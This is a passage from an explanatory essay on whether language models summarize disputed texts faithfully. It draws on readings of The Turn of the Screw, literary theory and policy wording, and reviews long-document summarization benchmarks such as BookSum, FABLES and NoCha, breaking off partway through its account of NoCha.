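# Do language models summarize disputed texts faithfully? Novels, philosophy and policy documents

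## What would it mean for a summary of a disputed text to be faithful?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People often use them to summarize reports, court rulings or whole books. Researchers who study these summaries usually want to know whether they are *faithful*, meaning that the source supports every claim in the summary. A *claim* is one checkable statement, often a single sentence.

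That test is sensible when nobody contests what a text means, but the meaning of many long texts is contested. Some novels never resolve their central question, some philosophers have had rival schools of interpreters for centuries, and diplomats word some agreements so that governments with opposed aims can sign them. A *reading* is an account of what a text, or part of it, means. A *disputed reading* is one that some competent readers defend and others reject, both on the basis of the text. A model is *settling a reading* when it states one disputed reading as plain fact about the text.

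A summary of a disputed text should meet a stricter standard, *interpretive faithfulness*. It should present a question as open if the text and its competent readers leave it open, and as settled if they settle it. This rules out false doubt as well as false certainty. A *hedge*, a word or phrase such as "may" or "suggests" that limits how firmly a writer asserts something, is appropriate on a point that readers contest but misleading on one that nobody contests.

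### How a model summarizes a long text

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. If a book fits in the window, the user can put all of it in the prompt and the model summarizes it in one go. If it does not fit, software has to cut the book into chunks.

*BooookScore* (2023), a study of book-length summarization, describes two ways to turn chunks of a book into a single summary. In hierarchical merging, the model first summarizes each chunk separately. It then merges as many neighboring summaries as fit in its context window, with the preceding merged summary included for context, and repeats the merging level by level until one summary remains. In incremental updating, the model summarizes the first chunk, then revises that summary with each later chunk. Whenever the summary exceeds a set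 length, the model is prompted to compress it. *Designing Algorithms Empowered by Language Models* (2024) compares the two methods only on cost, because summary quality is hard to measure. Context windows have grown considerably since 2023, but *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a framework for testing book summaries, still used both methods, with chunks of around 2,048 tokens.

When a model summarizes a book in chunks, it never sees the whole book at once, and a detail must be kept through several rounds of compression to reach the final summary. With a famous book, the model can also draw on its *parametric memory*, which is what it retains from training, as opposed to the text in its prompt. Its training data may well have included many essays about the book.

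### Ghosts or delusions: "The Turn of the Screw"

Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, an 1898 novella, is one of the best-documented cases of disputed readings in literature. In a prologue, a man named Douglas prepares to read aloud a manuscript that his sister's former governess left him. The rest of the book is that manuscript, in which she tells her own story. At twenty she takes charge of two orphans, Miles and Flora, at a country house. Their uncle, who hires her, insists that she never trouble him. She sees a strange man on a tower, and later a strange woman across a lake. She concludes that they are the ghosts of Peter Quint, the uncle's valet, and Miss Jessel, her predecessor, and that they have come for the children. Mrs. Grose, the housekeeper, takes Flora away, and Miles dies in the governess's arms.

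Critics who think the ghosts are real are called apparitionists, and their opponents are called non-apparitionists. Kirby (1991), in *New criticism (apparitionist)*, could still sort almost every interpretation of the book into one of these camps.

*The Turn of the Screw and Edmund Wilson* (Seaton, 2014) points out that early readers took the ghosts for granted and that James himself called the book a ghost story. The best evidence that the ghosts are real comes in the fifth chapter, when the governess describes the man she has seen: red curling hair, small whiskers, no hat, and smart clothes that are not his own. Mrs. Grose names him as Quint and then reveals that Quint is dead. Nothing in the narrative suggests that the governess had ever heard his name. Later Mrs. Grose, shocked by the language Flora has begun to use, declares "I believe." Douglas, who knew the governess years afterward,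 also vouches for her warmly. *James's Air of Evil* (Evans, 1949) argues at length that the ghosts are real. Evans thought it proved little that Mrs. Grose never sees one, since ghosts in literature have always been able to appear to some people and not to others. He also italicized "dispossessed" in James's closing sentence, which describes the boy's heart as it stops, because the word implies that something had possessed it.

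The opposing view came later. Edna Kenton, whom Evans credits as the first critic to state it outright, held that the ghosts were figures in the governess's troubled mind. The critic Edmund Wilson made this reading famous in the 1930s with his diagnosis of "a neurotic case of sex repression." The text gives it considerable support. The governess is the only person who definitely sees anything. When she points out Miss Jessel across the lake, Flora says she sees nobody and never has, and Mrs. Grose sees nothing either. Quint first appears while the governess is walking in the grounds and daydreaming that her employer, whom she has met twice and fallen for, might appear and smile at her. In Wilson (1977), *Otra vuelta a Otra vuelta de tuerca*, a Spanish version of Wilson's essay, even Miles's death has a natural cause. The frantic boy asks where Quint is, the governess cries "There, there!",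 he takes this for an answer, and the expectation of seeing something frightens him to death.

Quint's description was the hardest point for Wilson to explain, and for a time it led him to withdraw the theory. His eventual reply rests on a slip of the tongue in the second chapter. When the governess remarks that the master seems to like his governesses young and pretty, Mrs. Grose answers, "Oh, he *did*," then hastily adds that she means the master. Wilson says this gives the governess a hint that another man once lived in the house. His reply is ingenious but thin, because the hint doesn't explain how she knew the man had red hair. A skeptic could add that the governess tells Mrs. Grose she has "made sure" the stranger was nobody from the village, so she may have made inquiries that she never narrates. Neither point rules out the ghosts, and neither side has an answer that forces the other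 to concede.

Many later critics stopped arguing for one reading over the other. *Sensing Ambiguity in Henry James' "The Turn of the Screw"* (Makarenkov and Segalovitz, 2020) associates Christine Brooke-Rose, Shoshana Felman and Shlomith Rimmon-Kenan with a shift toward the view that James built the story to support both readings throughout. According to *How the Screw Is Turned* (1983), James often changed the governess's "I saw" or "I believed" to "I felt" when he revised the story. These changes fit that view, but they also fit Wilson's. Wilson himself granted that a reader can take everything in the story in either sense. But some critics still take sides. Seaton thinks Wilson got the book wrong, while Literary Matters' *That Ain't No Ghost, Ma'am* reads the ghosts as projections of the governess's sexual anxiety.

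Makarenkov and Segalovitz also tried to measure the novella's ambiguity. They listed words for the insanity reading (such as "nerves" and "insane") and the ghost reading (such as "apparition" and "evil"), then calculated how close the novella's vocabulary is to each list. With word associations learned from James's own works, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.205 for insanity and 0.198 for ghosts, though other lists gave wider gaps. The result is some evidence about the novella's vocabulary, but it cannot establish that both readings are defensible, since a straightforward ghost story might also have a nervous heroine.

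Because the evidence is spread across the novella, a summary made in chunks may lose some of it. At 2,048 tokens a chunk, the novella would break into roughly twenty-five or thirty pieces. Mrs. Grose's slip and her identification of Quint are three chapters apart, so they would fall in different pieces. The slip looks trivial to anyone who does not yet know why it matters, so a model summarizing the second chapter by itself has little reason to keep it.

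### Ambiguity, vagueness, dispute and plain error

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An *ambiguous* term has two or more distinct meanings, as when "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A *vague* term has one meaning with unclear boundaries. Everyone knows what "tall" means, but no particular height makes a person tall. James's novella has both. Mrs. Grose's "he" is ambiguous between the master and Quint. When Douglas calls the young governess "nervous," the word is merely vague, and choosing between senses would not settle where nervousness begins.

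A dispute among interpreters is different because it is a fact about readers and the arguments they can make from the text. It may arise from an ambiguous word, as the dispute over "dispossessed" does, but it doesn't have to. The governess's reports of seeing Quint are mostly clear English, and critics disagree about whether to trust her. Software that searched the novella for ambiguous sentences could therefore miss the main dispute.

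Readers also make plain errors about things the text settles. CrimeReads' *On Spiritualism and the Afterlife in Henry James' Turn of the Screw* calls Quint a gardener, but he was a valet, and no school of criticism holds otherwise. Errors of this kind can still favor one side of a dispute. Makarenkov and Segalovitz's plot summary says that Mrs. Grose recognizes both ghosts from the governess's descriptions, which would strengthen the case that the ghosts are real. In the novella she recognizes only Quint that way. The governess herself identifies the woman at the lake as her dead predecessor, and Mrs. Grose just supplies the name. The same summary says that the governess had a long illness before she took the job, which would strengthen the case that she is deluded, but the prologue's account of her hiring mentions no illness.

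Gur-Arieh and colleagues coined *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a model picks one of several legitimate meanings without the human debate that would normally decide between them. They exclude words that have several senses but only one that fits the context, and they accept that models often have to pick one meaning to be useful. Their argument is conceptual and concerns terms such as "hate speech" or "qualified" in content moderation and hiring; they don't test how models summarize novels. Settling a reading is closely related to ambiguity collapse, but it involves the meaning of a whole book, and there are already critics who read the book differently.

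### Three one-sentence summaries

Suppose three models each summarize the novella in a sentence.

- The ghost summary: A young governess discovers that the ghosts of two former employees are preying on the children in her care, and the boy dies as she frees him.
- The delusion summary: A young governess, infatuated with her absent employer, imagines that ghosts are preying on the children in her care and frightens the boy to death.
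- The report summary: A young governess says that she has seen the ghosts of two former employees and believes that they are preying on the children in her care; the boy dies in her arms.

A claim-by-claim check for ordinary faithfulness would probably rate the ghost summary higher than the delusion summary. The governess narrates the hauntings as fact, so there is support for the ghost summary throughout the book. No sentence states that she imagines anything, so a reader has to infer it. How evaluators should label such inferred claims is a separate problem, but a test that matches sentences to sentences will tend to count an unreliable narrator's statements as fact.

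The report summary comes closest to interpretive faithfulness through *attribution*, which means stating whose view a sentence expresses, such as the narrator's, the author's, a critic's or a party's. It rightly states the boy's death as fact, since every reading agrees that he dies. But a newcomer would not learn from it that anyone has ever doubted the governess. The wording may not be fully neutral either, because some readers hear doubt in "says that she has seen".

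A longer summary can set out the readings themselves, and two measures then apply. *Coverage* is the share of documented readings that the summary mentions. *Validity* is the share of the readings it mentions that are documented. Suppose four readings of this novella are documented: the ghosts are real, the governess imagines them, James made the question unanswerable, and Mrs. Grose is the villain. (*How the Screw Is Turned* recounts that Eric Solomon argued for the last reading by the methods of Sherlock Holmes.) A summary that mentions the first two and an invented theory that Miles murdered Quint has a coverage of two in four and a validity of two in three.

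### Misleading without a false sentence

The ghost summary and the delusion summary both mislead because each presents one disputed reading as settled, and a newcomer who read only one of them would take it for the plot. Critics have been able to defend both for so long because the text doesn't plainly contradict any statement in either.

A summary can also favor one reading without stating it, by omitting the evidence for a rival. A summary of *The Turn of the Screw* might report that only the governess claims to see the ghosts, that Mrs. Grose sees nothing at the lake, and that Flora denies seeing anyone there. All of that is accurate, but if the summary omits that Mrs. Grose recognizes Quint from the governess's description, a newcomer to the story will conclude that the governess is deluded. If it includes the recognition but omits the scene at the lake, the same newcomer will conclude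 that the house is haunted.

A summary can also become unfaithful by leaving out who makes a claim. In The Turn of the Screw, the governess announces that Quint "was looking for little Miles." When Mrs. Grose asks how she knows, she can only repeat that she knows. A summary that says "Quint is looking for Miles" reports her conviction as an event. Human readers make the same error when they believe that Mrs. Grose recognized both ghosts, which is only something the governess claims three chapters after Quint is named. In chunked summarization, the risk recurs at every merge because a model told to compress may cut a phrase like "the governess believes that."

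*Framing* means making one view of a matter more prominent through emphasis, omission or choice of words. It overlaps with leaving out evidence, but a summary can include all the evidence and still frame it. For example, a summary might introduce the governess either as a sheltered young woman in love with a man she has met twice, or as the most agreeable governess that Douglas, looking back over decades, had ever known. Both descriptions come from the prologue. The rest of the summary could be identical in both versions, and an editor who checked either one against the book sentence by sentence would find no errors.

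## Can a summary avoid taking sides at all?

Two accurate summaries of *The Turn of the Screw* can lead a newcomer to opposite views of the governess through emphasis alone. A skeptic might conclude that every summary does something of the kind, and that a neutral summary of a disputed text is impossible. The best argument for this has three premises:

1. A summary must leave out most of the text.
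2. Deciding what to leave out takes a judgment about what matters in the text.
3. What matters in a text depends on what the text means, so that judgment rests on a reading.

The argument from selection is that if all three claims are true, every summary depends on an interpretation, and a summary of a disputed text takes a side.

The American literary theorist Stanley Fish, in *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?*, comes close to arguing that a summary can't avoid taking sides. He discusses a critic, Stephen Booth, who introduced a book on Shakespeare's sonnets by promising to describe the poems without explaining them. Fish replies that even someone who wants "simply to present" a text has to describe it, and that a description needs some prior idea of what there is to describe. Booth saw a sonnet as an experience that unfolds line by line. A critic who saw it as an object with a meaning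 inside it would describe something else.

Fish was writing about critics, not summarizers, and most of the examples in this debate are poems that fit on a page. Applying the arguments to novels and treaties therefore takes some care.

### How strong are the premises?

The first premise is well supported. James's novella is about 43,000 words long, so a 200-word summary is about 0.5% of its length.

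A program could summarize a book without making a judgment about that particular book by keeping the first sentence of every chapter. But someone would still have to decide that first sentences were worth keeping, and the result could favor one side by accident.

The third premise matters most, and it has serious support. The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, author of *Truth and Method* (1960), held that people always read from a standpoint. *Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) explains his phrase "fusion of horizons" to mean that meaning emerges from the interaction between a reader's background and a work, rather than being fixed in the work. *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) describes the related idea of the hermeneutic circle, in which readers interpret each part of a text by anticipating the whole, then revise their view of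 the whole as they read. Someone who opens James's book expecting a ghost story will notice the stranger's red hair, because it turns out to match a dead man's, while someone steeped in Freud will notice that the governess was daydreaming about her employer when the stranger appeared. If each had to summarize the book in 200 words, they might well keep different details.

Fish supports the premise with how critics have read William Blake's poem "The Tyger". In 1954 Kathleen Raine argued that the tiger is evil. Part of her evidence was the word "forests" in the second line, which she said Blake used only for the natural, fallen world. Ten years later E. D. Hirsch argued that the poem celebrates the tiger. He cited the same word, because forests suggested to him tall, straight forms and an orderly world. Fish concludes that the word can't be used to settle the disagreement, since each critic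 read it to fit an interpretation they already held.

But a summarizer can keep a detail without holding either of two rival readings, because the detail can matter to both for opposite reasons. Raine and Hirsch disagreed about what "forests" conveys, yet both thought it important. Both could also have accepted the sentence "The speaker asks who made the tiger, and whether the same maker made the lamb." Mrs. Grose's recognition of Quint similarly matters to both sides, since believers in the ghosts rely on it and Edmund Wilson had to answer it.

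W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) is about disputes over concepts, but one of its observations also applies to disputes over texts. Even when a dispute seems endless, one side can produce evidence whose force its opponents recognize without being converted. A summarizer can therefore keep the evidence that each side admits it has to answer. This takes knowledge of the dispute, which a person can have without taking a position in it.

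Fish has a good reply, which is that Blake's poem doesn't itself raise the question of whether the tiger is good or evil. Critics raised it, and they could have asked about the tiger's age instead. In the same way, a summary of James built around whether the ghosts are real has less room for what a reader interested in servants and masters would want to know. This part of the argument from selection stands, because even a summary that is fair to the rival answers to one question can't give equal room to every question someone might ask.

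### Partial summaries are not equally partisan

Even if every summary takes sides to some degree, some are much more one-sided than others. Wilson would have rejected a summary of James's novella that states the hauntings as fact and accepted one that says the governess reports them. A critic who believes in the ghosts could accept both, so the second is less partisan. A summary can be tested by asking whether informed defenders of each reading would accept every sentence. It can pass this test and still omit one side's best evidence, so a reader also has to check for omissions. Even with both checks, many pairs of summaries would be hard to rank, but a few clear cases are enough to show that summaries are not all equally partisan.

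A summary can take a side even by calling the text ambiguous. John Milton's twentieth sonnet invites a friend to enjoy food, wine and music, and ends by saying that a man who can judge those delights, "and spare / To interpose them oft, is not unwise." If "spare" means "leave time for", Milton is recommending the pleasures. If it means "refrain from", he is warning against too many of them. *Interpreting the Variorum* (Fish, 1976) recounts how the two editors of a scholarly commentary disagreed about the line. A. S. P. Woodhouse declared "refrain from" clearly the better reading. Douglas Bush, apparently writing after Woodhouse's death, added a bracketed paragraph that reviewed much of the same evidence and came to the opposite conclusion.

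Fish thought both editors were asking the wrong question. In his view, readers have always hesitated over the word, and the poem leaves them to decide how often to indulge. His reading is attractive, but it conflicts with both of the others. A summary therefore sides with Fish if it says "Milton leaves the decision to the reader", but it can leave the dispute open by saying "editors disagree about whether Milton recommends these pleasures or warns against overdoing them". Similarly, a summary that says James made his novella's central question unanswerable takes a side, since some critics reject that view.

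Later in the essay, Fish concedes that his account of what really happens to Milton's readers is also an interpretation. He says the only choice is whether to interpret knowingly. By that reasoning, a summary should disclose that it is an interpretation.

### Whose meaning should a summary report?

Hirsch thought that interpreters could do more than disclose which side they take. In *The Aims of Interpretation*, he separates a text's *meaning*, usually its whole verbal meaning, from its *significance*, which is that meaning in relation to something outside the text, such as another era or system of values. He holds that readers should try to reconstruct the meaning the author intended and that they can succeed, although they can never be certain that they have. He regards this aim as an ethical choice, not one that the nature of a text forces on readers.

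On this view, a dispute about what an author meant can have a right answer, and it may be acceptable for a summary to give it. James's description of his book as a ghost story would be important evidence. But he could also have intended to leave the matter open, and because we can't be certain, a summary that favors one answer should make that clear and include the reasons. It should also separate meaning from significance. "James shows a governess losing her mind" is a claim about meaning, whereas "the book now reads as a study of how little power governesses had" is about significance. A summary that mixes the two attributes a later reader's interests to James.

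*The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* objects that Hirsch wanted a science of interpretation, needed an object for it to study, and so devised "the author's meaning" as something that exists independently of the interpreter. Hirsch responds to theorists who deny that correct interpretation is possible by recalling that one of them once told him he had misinterpreted the theorist's writings. The story suggests that people who argue about interpretation expect others to understand them. But that theorist was alive to correct Hirsch, and the story gives no reason to think that anyone can now recover what James, who is dead, privately intended about Quint.

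By contrast, if every reading comes from a standpoint, as Gadamer argues, an honest summary should identify its own. Kommers and colleagues apply this to AI systems, whose interfaces often present the model as if it had a god's-eye view. They want people to be able to see that such a system offers one specific perspective. Razeghi uses the term *interpretive misplacement* for treating a model's reading as settled meaning when it comes with no stated frame, no defensible alternatives and no way to find the supporting passages. Both works are conceptual, and neither tests how models summarize disputed books. Nobody can list all of their own assumptions, but a summary can at least say where a reading comes from, for instance that the delusion reading became famous in the 1930s.

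For Fish, the standpoint belongs mainly to groups. An *interpretive community* consists of people who share strategies for making sense of texts, and he uses the idea to explain both why readers agree and why they disagree in orderly ways. A summary written on his principles would say who holds each reading, and its author would expect the list to change, as Fish had seen it do. An influential essay by W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley had made it an error for critics to discuss a poem's effect on its readers, and a reviewer could dismiss a book just by pointing out that it did so. By the time Fish wrote, the study of readers' responses had its own newsletter and regular workshops.

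The critic Cleanth Brooks worried about what even a fair summary loses. His *The Heresy of Paraphrase* calls the structure of a poem "a pattern of resolved stresses" and contrasts it with the logical structure of the statement that readers extract from it. A poem holds contrary attitudes together without letting one cancel another. Someone who reads that James's ghosts "may be real or imagined" learns that there is a question, but doesn't feel the pull of each answer in turn. Hirsch argues that different words can express the same meaning, which limits the damage from rewording, but a summary also shortens the text. Brooks's point is a reason not to mistake any summary for the work, but it gives little support to the charge that all summaries take sides, because the loss occurs whichever reading a summary favors. The same loss may occur with some policy documents. A compromise clause that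 negotiators worded to preserve two opposed aims loses its balance when a summarizer turns it into a plain statement.

### Some readings are wrong

A summarizer who accepts all this risks treating even bad readings as respectable. The Italian novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco (1990) argued in *Interpretation and Overinterpretation* that critics had allowed interpreters too much freedom. He imagined Jack the Ripper claiming to have acted on his interpretation of the Gospel of Luke. Almost everyone would call that a bad interpretation, and one clear case is enough to show that interpretations can be judged by public criteria.

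Eco distinguishes the intention of the text from what the author intended and what the reader wants. Readers can only guess at it, but they can test their interpretation of a passage by checking whether the rest of the text confirms or challenges it. His example of an interpretation that fails this test is Gabriele Rossetti's. Rossetti believed that Dante was a Freemason and searched his poetry for a Masonic emblem made up of a rose, a cross and a pelican. Eco reports that the word for "rose" appears eleven times in the *Divine Comedy* and the word for "cross" seventeen times, but never together, and that the only pelican is nowhere near a rose. There is also no accepted evidence of Masonic lodges of this kind before the eighteenth century, some four hundred years after Dante.

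Eco was gentler with Geoffrey Hartman, who heard "die" and "urn" in the word "diurnal" in a Wordsworth poem about a dead girl, than with the Masonic reading of Dante. He thought Hartman's evidence weak, but the reading fits the poem's subject and nothing in the poem contradicts it. A summary of Dante has no such reason to mention the Freemasons, but a summary of criticism on Wordsworth's poem could reasonably include Hartman's reading and attribute it to him.

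Fish agrees that critics are right to rule some readings out, but he denies that the text is the basis for doing so. As an example, he invents a reading of "The Tyger" as the lament of a man who has eaten forbidden tiger meat and feels it burning in his stomach. He grants that this reading is ridiculous but argues that a critic could make it respectable by finding a suitable source among Blake's stranger beliefs.

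Eco and Fish both cite Augustine's *On Christian Doctrine*, for opposite purposes. Eco takes from it the rule that one part of a text can refute an interpretation of another part. Fish takes from it the advice that when a passage of Scripture doesn't seem to teach love of God and neighbor, the reader should treat it as figurative and keep working until it does. A reader who follows that advice will never find a passage that challenges their interpretation. This is a weakness in Eco's test, as *The Turn of the Screw* shows. Mrs. Grose's recognition of Quint challenges the delusion reading, so Wilson found a slip of the tongue that might explain it away. The test can rule out the mistaken claim that Quint was a gardener, but not Wilson's reading. Eco also asks how economical an interpretation is compared with its rivals. Wilson's is uneconomical, but critics disagree about whether that is reason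 enough to reject it.

A summarizer can usually avoid taking sides between Eco and Fish. The tiger-meat reading doesn't belong in a summary, whether the poem or the profession rules it out. The dispute would matter if a reader had a strong case from the text but no other critics agreed with her. Her reading could pass Eco's test, while Fish would probably say that it has no standing until other critics feel obliged to argue against it.

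### When the dispute is about one word

Policy documents often use terms whose meaning is disputed. Gallie calls a concept *essentially contested* when people inevitably and endlessly dispute its proper use. These disputes are genuine and rest on respectable arguments, but no argument can settle them. His examples include art, social justice and democracy. Such a concept must express approval of an achievement that has several parts, which people can rank differently, and that is open to change as circumstances change. Each party must know that others contest its use of the concept. All parties must also look back to a common model, because otherwise they might just be using one word for two things, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain that model's achievement.

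According to Gallie, democracy can mean primarily that a majority can choose and remove governments, that citizens have an equal chance of reaching political office, or that they take a continuous part in political life. Suppose an agreement commits its signatories to "democratic institutions" and a summary says they promised competitive elections. That wording adopts the first meaning, and a government that signed with the third in mind could fairly object. Gallie thought that people in the West who treated the first as an absolute requirement were confused. A careful summary would keep the phrase "democratic institutions" and, if the record shows it, say how each government understood it.

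Fewer disputes involve essentially contested concepts than it might seem. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, a short piece for medical educators, stresses that not every contested concept counts as essentially contested. "Ghost" doesn't in the argument over James's story, because it is not a term of approval and the two camps disagree about whether the story contains any ghosts, not about what the word means.

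### A standard that survives the disagreement

These positions are compatible with a modest standard, under which a summarizer marks the points in dispute, keeps attribution, and does not invent disputes. A summarizer can meet this standard while having a standpoint, which Gadamer and Fish think is unavoidable, and without treating all readings as equally good, which Hirsch and Eco would refuse to do. If the evidence favors one side, the summarizer can say so, as long as it presents this as a judgment and mentions that others disagree.

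The ban on inventing disputes matters as much as the other two rules. "Some readers believe that Miles survives" would look balanced but misrepresent the book. On Eco's view, the text rules out that reading. On Fish's view, a dispute requires people who actually disagree, and no school of James critics defends the claim that Miles survives.

The standard can be hard to meet because it often requires knowledge that isn't in the text. A reader of James's novella alone wouldn't learn that Wilson and his opponents argued about it. A summarizer can look up the critics of a famous book, but a policy paper published this morning has none yet, so the summarizer has to work out from the wording where competent readers are likely to disagree.

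## What do benchmarks of long-document summarization measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of texts and tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. The best-known benchmarks for long-document summarization test whether a summary is accurate, complete or easy to follow, but none tests whether it leaves a disputed reading open. They are still relevant, because a summary that gets the plot wrong can't be fair to either side of a dispute about it. Under their rules, a claim that careful readers would contest usually either earns credit or is kept out of the test.

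### How claim-based evaluation works

Much current work on faithfulness scores a summary one claim at a time, in four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into claims. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "he dies in her arms" becomes "Miles dies in the governess's arms".
2. A reader who knows the book, or a program that searches it, looks for passages that support or contradict each claim.
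3. The reader or a model labels each claim. In the simplest scheme, a supported claim gets 1 and any other claim gets 0.
4. The average of the labels is the summary's score.

For a summary with n claims labeled F₁ to Fₙ, the score is F = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n.

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, recommended this kind of scoring over asking people to rate a whole summary at once. They compared the two methods on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers, with three judges for each summary. On the stories, the judges' scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 18.5 points out of 100 when they rated it whole, and 6.8 points when they judged it clause by clause. Judging only a random half of the clauses, which reduces the work, put the summaries in much the same order as judging all of them (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means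 an identical order). Krishna and colleagues also surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% reported no human evaluation of the long summaries.

Agreement among judges is useful, but it doesn't show that they have noticed a dispute. For example, three judges who all trust a novel's narrator will agree with each other even if other readers dispute her account.

The labels also depend on what counts as support. Krishna and colleagues count a statement as an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source does not state, heavily imply or logically entail it. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), which deals with book-length texts, is more generous, and its prompt for judging summaries of novels counts "reasonable conclusions" from the text as faithful. Evaluators need some rule of this kind because novels leave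 much unsaid, but two careful readers can draw reasonable conclusions that contradict each other.

### A perfect score for one side

Suppose a model summarizes *The Turn of the Screw*, and a program splits the summary into eight claims:

1. A governess takes charge of two orphans, Miles and Flora, at a country house.
2. Their uncle insists that she never trouble him.
3. Peter Quint, the uncle's former valet, is dead.
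4. Quint's ghost appears on a tower.
5. The ghost of Miss Jessel, the previous governess, appears across a lake.
6. The ghosts have come for the children.
7. Mrs. Grose, the housekeeper, takes Flora away.
8. Miles dies in the governess's arms.

A labeler could find support for all eight claims, and for claims 4 to 6 a quotation from the governess would be enough. The summary would score 100%, even though it treats the book's central dispute as settled.

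Suppose a second summary says instead, in claims 4 to 6, that the governess imagines Quint, that she imagines Miss Jessel, and that she is wrong to think they have come for the children. A labeler who requires a sentence in the book to support each claim will reject all three and give the summary 5/8. A labeler who accepts reasonable inferences, and finds Edmund Wilson's argument reasonable, will give it 8/8. Two summaries that contradict each other on the book's main question can therefore both get a perfect score.

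A third summary attributes the sightings and the fear for the children to the governess and adds a ninth claim, that critics disagree about whether the ghosts are real. The novella doesn't mention critics, so the ninth claim fails a check against the source alone.

| Summary | Score if the text must state each claim | Score if reasonable inferences count |
|---|---|---|
| States that the ghosts are real | 8/8 = 100% | 8/8 = 100% |
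| States that the governess imagines them | 5/8 = 62.5% | 8/8 = 100% |
| Attributes the sightings and mentions the critics' dispute | 8/9 = 89% | 8/9 = 89% |

The summary that treats the dispute most fairly never comes first, and under the second rule it comes last.

A labeler who distrusted the governess could mark claims 4 to 6 as impossible to verify, if the scheme has such a label. Even then, the average score wouldn't reflect how much those claims matter, because Krishna and colleagues give every unit of a summary equal weight, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In a summary of 25 claims, a single claim that settles the book's central question can lower the score by at most four points, the same as a mistake about Quint's job.

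### BookSum and the missing analysis

An older method compares a model's summary with a reference summary written by a person. *BookSum* (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) applies it to novels, plays and stories that are out of copyright. It pairs 405 summaries with whole books, which average about 113,000 tokens, and includes many more summaries of chapters and paragraphs. The summaries came from pages saved in the Web Archive, many of them probably from online study guides, since the team used such guides to match chapter titles.

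The main score, ROUGE, measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. On single words, the best system scored 39.9 for whole books, compared with 5.3 for three random sentences from the book and 46.3 for sentences that a program picked from the book using the reference. Kryściński and colleagues themselves considered word overlap inadequate for summaries that rephrase so much. They also hired people to rate the summaries, but these raters checked factual accuracy only for single paragraphs because checking a chapter or book would have taken too long.

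Before pairing texts with summaries, the team deleted analysis that was not directly related to the summary's content. This was a sensible way to isolate the plot, but students would expect a study guide to discuss critics' disagreements in its analysis. If the reference summary for a book like James's treats a ghost as real, a model scores points for doing the same but none for mentioning rival interpretations.

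BookSum has one advantage over most of its successors because its books are old, and readers have argued about many of them for long enough to leave documented disputes.

### Coherence without the book

*BooookScore*, the 2023 study that compared two ways of summarizing a book in chunks, also introduced a score for coherence. Its annotators read GPT-4's summaries of 100 recently published books and made 1,193 annotations marking the places that confused them. The researchers identified eight types of coherence error from these annotations, such as an event with no apparent cause or a character who appears without introduction. The score is the share of sentences in a summary that contain none of these errors, as judged by a language model.

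The judge is given the summary but not the book, so it can't check claims about what the book means. A summary of Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* that says the ghosts are real and one that says the governess imagines them could both get full marks. A summary that leaves the question open might score lower than either if the judge counted the ambiguity as a missing explanation.

### FABLES: readers who know the book

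For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 readers who had already read one or more recent books for pleasure and could therefore check a summary against the whole book. The 26 books were nearly all from 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have been trained on them or on summaries of them. Five models each summarized every book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers labeled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave reasons, and quoted evidence where they could.

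Readers rated 91% of the claims from Claude 3 Opus as faithful, compared with 78% for both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 72% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 69% for Mixtral. At most five of the 130 summaries had only faithful claims. These models are now out of date, so the percentages don't describe what current models can do, but the readers' difficulties will stay relevant for longer.

Claims about theme were hard to document. One reader knew at once whether a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism" but struggled to find a quotation to prove it. Kim and colleagues concluded that the evidence for such a claim may be the entire book, and that citing all of it is pointless. This is a serious problem in a disputed case, because a fair judge would need to see the passages each side relies on.

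Some of the errors in the data look like differences of interpretation. Of the 205 unfaithful claims the team analyzed, readers had rejected about 7% on subjective grounds. For example, a summary of Rebecca Ross's novel *Divine Rivals* described a character named Forest as torn between protecting his sister Iris and confronting his past actions. The reader rejected this because, in their view, Forest made no real effort to confront his past actions. Another reader of the same pages might disagree, but the claim counts as unfaithful in the data.

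Disagreements like this had little chance to appear because only two of the 26 books had a second reader. On 115 claims about those two books, the readers agreed 91% of the time and labeled about ten claims differently. For the other 24 books, one person decided every label, so the labels don't show which claims would divide readers.

Kim and colleagues also used the readers' general comments to sort the summaries' omissions into characters, events, details, relationships and themes. Readers complained of omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and in as many as 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and missing events were a particular problem for every model. Kim and colleagues also found that some models gave too much space to a book's ending. Counting a missing theme as a fault was an advance, because a claim-based score can measure only what a summary includes. But a summary that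 gives only one of two rival accounts of a theme has not omitted the theme, so this classification does not cover that fault.

Finally, the team tested whether models could do the labeling. Claude 3 Opus, with the whole book in its prompt, did best. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.955 for faithful claims but only 0.582 for unfaithful ones. The team left out every claim that readers had marked as partly supported or impossible to verify, because those labels are more subjective. This excluded the claims most likely to resemble a disputed reading.

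### NoCha: one true claim and one false one

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, tested comprehension directly with a benchmark called NoCha. Readers of 67 books, all but four of them new, wrote 1,001 pairs of claims. Each pair has one true and one false claim about the same event or character. One pair on NoCha's website is about *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery. The true claim says that a character named Nusis can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, despite her skills, while the false claim says that her skills let her do it. The model gets the full book and one claim at a time, and it earns credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

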